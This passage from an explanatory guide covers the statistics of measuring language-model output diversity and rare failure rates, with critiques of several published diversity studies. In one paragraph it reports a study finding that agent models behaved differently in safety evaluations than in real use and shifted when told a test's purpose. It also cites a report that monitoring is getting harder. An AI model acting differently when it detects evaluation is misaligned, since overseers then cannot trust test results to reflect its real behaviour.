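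The weighted share of harmful outputs estimates the original model's failure rate. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a rate of one in 10,000 from far fewer than 10,000 outputs. It works poorly for harmful replies that the unsafe version rarely gives, because the sample will usually miss them and the few that appear can have very large weights.

### Evidence from software fuzzing

Software testers face a similar problem with *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find faults. If a week of fuzzing finds no fault, testers want to know how likely the next input is to expose one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecological estimators to this question, treating each input as an organism and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

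Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. It generated 973 million inputs and found 5,392 different paths through the code, but no crashes. The Chao1 estimate of the total was 5,408 paths, which suggests that the fuzzer had found 99.7% of the paths it could reach. The estimated share was 77.6% after 12 hours and 97.7% after a day, so the last six days added only two percentage points. Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total, so the true shares may be smaller.

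If no fault has appeared, any fault must belong to an unseen category. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate of the total unseen probability therefore serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a fault. The bound can be very loose, since most new behaviours are harmless. Because it is an estimate, it can also be too low by chance.

Böhme also predicted what share of the program's statements further fuzzing would execute. Eight of 11 predictions were within one percentage point. The worst was made after ten minutes, when the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the statements. The predicted share five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual share was 83.3%. AFL keeps inputs that reveal new behaviour and generates variations of them, so the probabilities change during fuzzing, whereas the estimators assume they stay fixed.

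Automated searches for harmful prompts often adapt in the same way, so an evaluator should use them to find failures but estimate failure rates from a separate random sample. Böhme also stresses that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. For example, estimates from a fuzzer with a file-size limit don't cover faults that only larger files trigger.

### What larger samples cannot fix

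Every estimate in this section describes the model's behaviour on the kind of prompts in the test. If real users ask different things, a larger sample of test prompts will make the estimates more precise without making them more representative of real use. The evaluator can reduce this problem by drawing prompts at random from real use, where privacy rules allow, and by repeating the test as use changes.

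Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use, even when the tests resemble it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations. The models worked as agents on long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose had opposite effects.

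Monitoring models in real use could reveal such gaps, but the UK AI Security Institute reports signs from its pre-deployment testing that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### What to report

A published comparison should give readers enough information to check the sampling and repeat the analysis:

- the sampling frame for each model, including how the evaluator chose the prompts
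- the number of prompts, the draws per prompt and the typical length of outputs, before and after filtering
- the rule for sorting outputs into categories, and how often people agreed with it
- the order of diversity, the estimator, and whether averaging came before or after conversion to Hill numbers
- the estimated coverage for each model, with the numbers of singletons and doubletons
- the sample size or coverage at which the models are compared, and the rule for when to stop sampling
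- the method for confidence intervals, and whether it resampled prompts, outputs or both
- for a behaviour that never appeared, the upper bound and the number of independent draws behind it
- the count for every category on every prompt, as a data file

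## Checking published findings about model diversity

Published comparisons seldom include everything on this list, but a reader can usually work out from the methods whether small samples could have produced the result. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. How many outputs did the researchers draw per model and prompt, and were the draws independent?
2. Was the number equal for every model, including after filtering?
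3. Which order of diversity does the measure follow, and does it pair outputs with themselves?
4. How complete were the samples?
5. Did the researchers compare each source with a second sample from itself?
6. Would samples that were too small make the reported difference larger, smaller or reversed?

The last question often settles the matter. If the bias works against a finding, the finding is safer than it looks.

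### Which way the bias pushes

At equal sample sizes, undersampling usually shrinks the measured gap between two models, because it lowers the more diverse model's estimate more. This is clearest at order 2, where the average plug-in value depends only on the true value and the number of outputs, n. The more diverse model still tends to score higher, but the plug-in value cannot exceed n, so large differences look small. With ten outputs each, the tenfold difference between Wide and Narrow shrinks to a ratio of 2.4.

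An exception can occur at orders 0 and 1. If one model has a dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones, a small sample misses most of the tail and can rank the models incorrectly. The reversal of Wide and Tailed in richness is one example. At order 1, Tailed has an effective number of 20, so it is more diverse than a model with 15 equally likely answers. But with ten draws from each, the average plug-in entropy is 1.46 for Tailed and 1.93 for the other model. These convert to effective numbers of 4.3 and 6.9, so Tailed appears less diverse.

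| Measure | Error in small samples | Effect on a comparison at equal n |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories, entropy, Vendi score | Too low, especially for varied models | Gap usually too small, sometimes reversed |
| Order 2 with self-pairs | Too low, especially for varied models | Gap too small, but seldom reversed |
| Average agreement or similarity without self-pairs | None on average | None on average |
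| Jaccard similarity between models | Too low, especially for varied models | Models look too different |

Overlap measures need extra care because a more varied source scores as less similar to every source, including itself. Larger samples remove this effect for Jaccard similarity, where it is a sampling error, but not for the chance that two outputs match. Two identical copies of Narrow give matching answers 20% of the time, and two identical copies of Wide only 2% of the time, however many outputs the evaluator draws. Readers therefore need to know how often each model matches itself before they can interpret a low match rate between two models.

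The judgements below are inferences from each study's published design and figures, except where another team has re-examined the finding.

### Loss of diversity in post-training

Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced the effects of post-training through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The versions in the Think line learn to write out their reasoning before answering, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines are trained on example answers, then on preferred and rejected answers, then with reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

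The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt from each version, on 15 tasks with 164 to 817 prompts each, and removed the reasoning before measuring anything. The table gives their results for creative writing. The entailment-based distance is low when outputs imply one another and above 1 when they tend to contradict one another.

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct | Effect of drawing only 16 outputs |
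|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None on average |
| Entailment-based distance | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 | None on average |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | Too low, most of all for Base |
| Expectation-adjusted distinct | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | Depends on the amount of text |

Sampling-effort bias does not explain the fall in average embedding distance, because the formula leaves out self-pairs and every model version had the same number of outputs. Averaging over hundreds of prompts also removes most of the noise. Across all 15 tasks, the final Think and Instruct models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's distance, while the RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

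The Vendi scores probably understate how much diversity post-training removes. If every pair of outputs had the average similarity reported for creative writing, 16 outputs would give scores of 7.9 for the base model and 2.7 for Think, close to the published 6.9 and 2.6. Under the same assumption, 32 outputs would give 12.0 and 3.2, raising the ratio from 2.9 to 3.8. The published ratio applies to samples of 16 and should not be used as a general measure of the loss.

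Neither measure shows that the range of possible outputs has narrowed. If post-training turned Wide into Tailed, the Hill number of order 2 would fall from 50 to 4 while richness doubled. Sixteen outputs would reveal little about such a tail, since an answer with a 2% probability is missing from 72% of samples of that size. Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 answers had an effective number of 1.3 or 1.4 on some mathematics tasks. This is good evidence that typical answers are nearly identical, but an evaluator looking for rare behaviour would need many more draws.

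The claim that the collapse is "semantic, not lexical" is less secure. It relies on the expectation-adjusted distinct score, which often rose after post-training. At these lengths, the score can change with the amount of text. It also pools the words from all 16 outputs, so a model that repeats phrases within each story scores low even if its stories differ from one another. An appendix gives the average length for each task only across all 13 models, so readers can't tell whether the base model wrote more or less than the others. Recomputing the score from equal amounts of text would show whether length explains the rise.

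Temperature could also affect which training stage appears responsible for the loss of diversity. All the versions ran at a temperature of 0.6. By the distance measure, training on example answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. The researchers checked other settings only for the base model. Its average distance was 11% lower at 0.6 than at its recommended settings, a difference far too small to explain the overall loss.

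The trained versions might respond differently to temperature. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the self-similarity of stories from 99.2 to 76.9 for the OLMo model trained on example answers, but barely changed it for the other OLMo models tested. If Olmo 3 behaves the same way, a test at a temperature of 1 would show less of the loss occurring in the first stage and more in the later ones.

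Karouzos and colleagues also asked how much of the loss comes from removing wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right and Think got about 15. The Vendi score of the correct answers was 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 for Think. Think scored lower despite having the larger sample, so the true gap is probably wider. The average distance between correct answers, which sample size does not bias, was 0.135 for the base model and 0.050 for Think.

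The same calculation is much weaker for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The researchers conclude that less than 10% of the loss there reflects narrowing among correct programs. But according to their pass rates, the base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, while Think solved 96%. The comparison therefore uses correct programs for at most 23 problems from the base model and up to 157 from Think. The problems that a weak model can solve may allow less variety than the rest. A fair comparison would use only problems that both models solved several times, which would require many more attempts by the base model.

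The published tables contain averages for each task, which are enough to see the direction of these biases but not to correct them. Correcting an order-2 score requires the similarity of every pair of outputs. The code and the models' weights are public, so another team could generate new outputs and run all these checks.

### Whether models portray some groups as more uniform

The most cited evidence for this claim comes from *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024), which tested an older model, the version of GPT-3.5 available in July 2023. The researchers asked it for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women in 13 formats, such as stories, biographies and social media profiles. They collected 500 texts for each combination of group and format, or 52,000 in all. They then averaged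 the cosine similarity of the embeddings over every pair of texts that answered the same prompt.

Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations of pairwise similarity. The difference was 0.31 for texts about Asian Americans and 0.18 for texts about Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations.

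This design avoids the main sampling biases because every group had the same number of texts, the texts were of similar length, and the average left out self-pairs. The researchers chose 500 texts after pilots with 10 or 100 gave unstable estimates. That instability was random error, which affects unbiased averages as much as biased ones, so a study with ten texts per group could easily have found a difference in either direction.

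The published standard errors are too small. Lee and colleagues fitted their statistical models to 12,974,000 similarities, but each text appears in 499 of them, so the similarities are far from independent. In the worst case, all the variation would come from some texts being more typical than others. The standard errors would then be about 0.015 for the racial comparisons and 0.010 for gender, more than 20 times the published values. Even so, the racial differences would be at least ten standard errors from zero, and the gender difference would be between three and four.

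These differences therefore hold for the 13 formats tested. The study doesn't establish that they extend to other kinds of text, because its statistical model assumed that group differences were the same in every format. Resampling formats could easily make the small gender difference uncertain. The racial differences are more likely to hold, because they are larger and also appeared with six alternative ways of computing embeddings.

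The researchers interpret higher similarity as "a narrower range of human experience", which goes beyond what they measured. Average similarity behaves like a measure of order 2, so it mostly reflects the most common kinds of text. To compare ranges, an evaluator would have to sort the texts into categories of story or life experience and compare the groups at equal coverage. The original samples, with 500 texts per prompt, might be large enough.

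Reanalysis would require the original texts, because texts from a newer version of the model would come from a different sampling frame. The code is public, and anyone who has the original texts can recompute the standard errors without labelling anything.

Sampling settings are another possible source of the difference. *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025) compares stories about people from different racial and gender groups across a range of temperature and top-p settings. This check is useful because changing one setting can affect two distributions very differently. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance that two outputs agree from 25% to 98% for Tailed, but leaves it at 20% for Narrow. If stories about one group follow a dominant plot with many rare alternatives, a lower temperature could turn a slight difference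 between groups into a large one. Researchers who claim that stories about one group are more uniform should therefore specify the settings at which this holds.

Similarity within each group also does not measure erasure, a second kind of bias that Dhingra distinguishes from stereotyping. Erasure occurs when a model that receives no instruction about identity writes mostly about majority groups. Lee and colleagues named a group in every prompt, so their results do not measure erasure. The results of a study of erasure would depend directly on the number of outputs. A group that appears in 1% of a model's stories will be absent from about 37% of samples of 100 stories, so its absence from one sample would not show that the model never writes about it.

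### Convergence between models

Models from different companies may also give much the same answers. Jiang and colleagues argued this in their 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, which Karouzos and colleagues cite as evidence of high homogeneity across model families and sizes.

A report of strong convergence between models is unlikely to be an artefact of drawing too few outputs. If a study counts shared categories, undersampling misses some of them and makes the models look less alike than they are. If it averages the embedding similarity of outputs from different models, the number of outputs doesn't bias the result.

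The missing baseline is a bigger concern. Embeddings mostly reflect the topic, so any two sensible answers to the same question will score as fairly similar. Suppose the average similarity between two models' answers is 0.80. If the average similarity among each model's own answers is also 0.80, the models may be interchangeable on that question, but if it is 0.95, they answer it in clearly different ways. If answers from different people average 0.78, the question accounts for nearly all the similarity between the models. A convincing study would report all three figures for the same questions.

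Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined one prominent example, the claim that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. In their new sample, one cluster was far larger than the other. This seems to strengthen the claim that models converge on a favourite metaphor, but it contradicts the claim that there are two clusters similar in size.

Counts of distinct answers need more caution, because researchers often publish them as a share of the outputs. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, drew 15 outputs for each of the 100 questions in NoveltyBench and divided the number of distinct answers by 15. Qwen3-8B scored 28.6% when it reasoned in English, or about 4.3 distinct answers per question. Such shares fall as samples grow, so readers should not compare this score with one based on ten outputs per question.

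Xu and Zhang used the same number of outputs throughout their study. They had four models reason in one of 14 languages other than English before answering in English. The distinct-answer score rose by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points on average, and the average similarity between outputs fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Average similarity is not biased by the number of outputs, and it also indicates more diversity, so the direction of the effect is credible. The true effect is probably larger than reported. The advantage of mixing several languages over using just one grew with the number of outputs, as expected if small samples understate the difference.

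The benchmark also shows that models differ in how many distinct answers they give. Liu and colleagues asked 18 open models for 50 answers to each question. On one set of prompts from real users, a randomly chosen model gave about 28 distinct answers on average, and the model with the best overall score gave about 43. The second figure is close to the maximum of 50, which narrows the gap. If the answers had been independent draws from equally likely categories, these counts would imply about 38 and 150 categories, a ratio of 4 instead of 1.5.

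That calculation only illustrates the ceiling, because the answers each model listed in a single response were not independent draws. The equivalence classifier's false matches would also reduce the count most for the most varied model. A reader can trust that the models differ in how many distinct answers they list, but can't trust the published ratio.

Liu and colleagues also report that no model was best on every prompt. Choosing the best of the 18 for each prompt raised a score that combines distinctness and quality from 23.8% to 33.0%. Part of that gain must be luck, because the highest of 18 noisy scores would beat the average even if all the models were equally good. For a self-comparison baseline, one would draw a second list from every model and check how often the same model won again on the same prompt.

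There is indirect evidence that some of the gain is real. The researchers trained a program to choose a model from the prompt alone, and it scored 26.3%, which accounts for 2.5 points of the 9.2-point gain. The program is imperfect, so the real gain could be larger. Since the models have public weights, another team could generate the second set of lists.

### How much of the human range models reach

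The same problem is more acute when comparing models with people, because even another group of people would not reproduce every human response. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) included a self-comparison baseline in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They randomly split the human responses into two equal halves, a reference set and a held-out set. They then counted how many reference responses had a held-out response nearby, and how many had a model output nearby when the model supplied as many outputs as there were held-out responses.

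"Nearby" means within a fixed distance in embedding space. The researchers set this distance to the median distance from a reference response to its 15th nearest neighbour. They call the share of responses reached "coverage", but "reach" is a safer name here because this share is different from sample coverage.

The study used three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten words as unrelated as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. It tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, and averaged the results over 50 random divisions of the human responses.

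| Task | Outputs per source | Reach, held-out humans | Reach, average model | Reach, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope uses | 2,000 | 89% | 35% | 62% |
| Unrelated words | 500 | 89% | 39% | 67% |
| Fan fiction | 2,000 | 89% | 47% | 55% |

A second human sample of the same size reached only 89%, so it is fairer to compare the best model's 62% with that human baseline than with 100%.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the share of outputs that fell near at least one human response. For rope uses, this was 94% for the models and 90% for the held-out humans, and the models scored higher on the other two tasks as well. They did so because they stay close to common responses, whereas some people give responses unlike anyone else's. Higher overlap on this measure therefore doesn't mean that models write more like humans than humans do.

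The study also reports how the gap changes with sample size. The next table uses the best model for each task. The last column covers only the 30% of human responses furthest from the others.

| Task | Outputs per source | Model's reach ÷ human reach | Same ratio, outlying responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope uses | 200 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Rope uses | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated words | 50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
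| Unrelated words | 500 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Fan fiction | 200 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Fan fiction | 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

For rope uses and fan fiction, the overall gap narrows as samples grow, contrary to the usual rule, because reach cannot exceed 100%. Once the human sample has reached most of the common responses, its reach can rise only slightly, and the model's catches up. Among outlying responses, where neither source is near 100%, the gap widens on all three tasks. The overall ratio therefore depends on sample size, and the statement that models reach "roughly half as much" of the fan fiction as human writers applies to samples of 2,000.

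The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The researchers pooled all the outputs from the ten combinations of model and temperature, giving the models ten times as many outputs as the human sample. The pool still reached only 84% as much as the humans for rope uses, 89% for unrelated words and 79% for fan fiction. When they instead kept the mixture the same size as the human sample, it did better than the best single combination on only one task, and only slightly. This result also supports the claim of convergence, since models with very different habits should have reached more when combined, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because half of the mixture came from the low temperature.

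The size of the gap also depends on what counts as nearby. For fan fiction, the average ratio of model reach to human reach was 0.36 with a strict distance and 0.82 with a very loose one. The ratio stayed below 1 at every distance tested, and also when the researchers kept the median distance and switched to either of two other embedding models.

Human and automated judges compared some of the matched texts. They found clearly similar events in 32% of the fan-fiction pairs that matched a human text with a model text, compared with 42% of the nearest pairs of human texts. A stricter definition of a match could therefore widen the gap for stories.

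Other features of the design could exaggerate the gap between humans and models. The fan-fiction data do not identify authors, so both human halves may include stories by the same person, which are probably similar and would raise the human baseline. The human texts are excerpts that many people wrote for their own reasons, whereas each model answered one fixed prompt thousands of times. The models also wrote their fan fiction with a top-p of 0.9, which makes some rare continuations impossible at any sample size, while people had no such filter. Sampling settings clearly affect the results, since raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the models' average reach from 21% to 50% for rope uses.

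A fairer test would keep each writer's work in one half, vary the prompts and turn off truncation. Most of this is feasible, since the rope and word-list responses and the models' weights are public. The researchers also kept links to the stories, so someone could look up who wrote the ones still online. The test should also include newer models, since all five date from 2024 or early 2025. Until such a test is run, the evidence supports a real shortfall for these models at these settings, concentrated in unusual responses, but it doesn't support any single figure for how much of human variety language models can produce.
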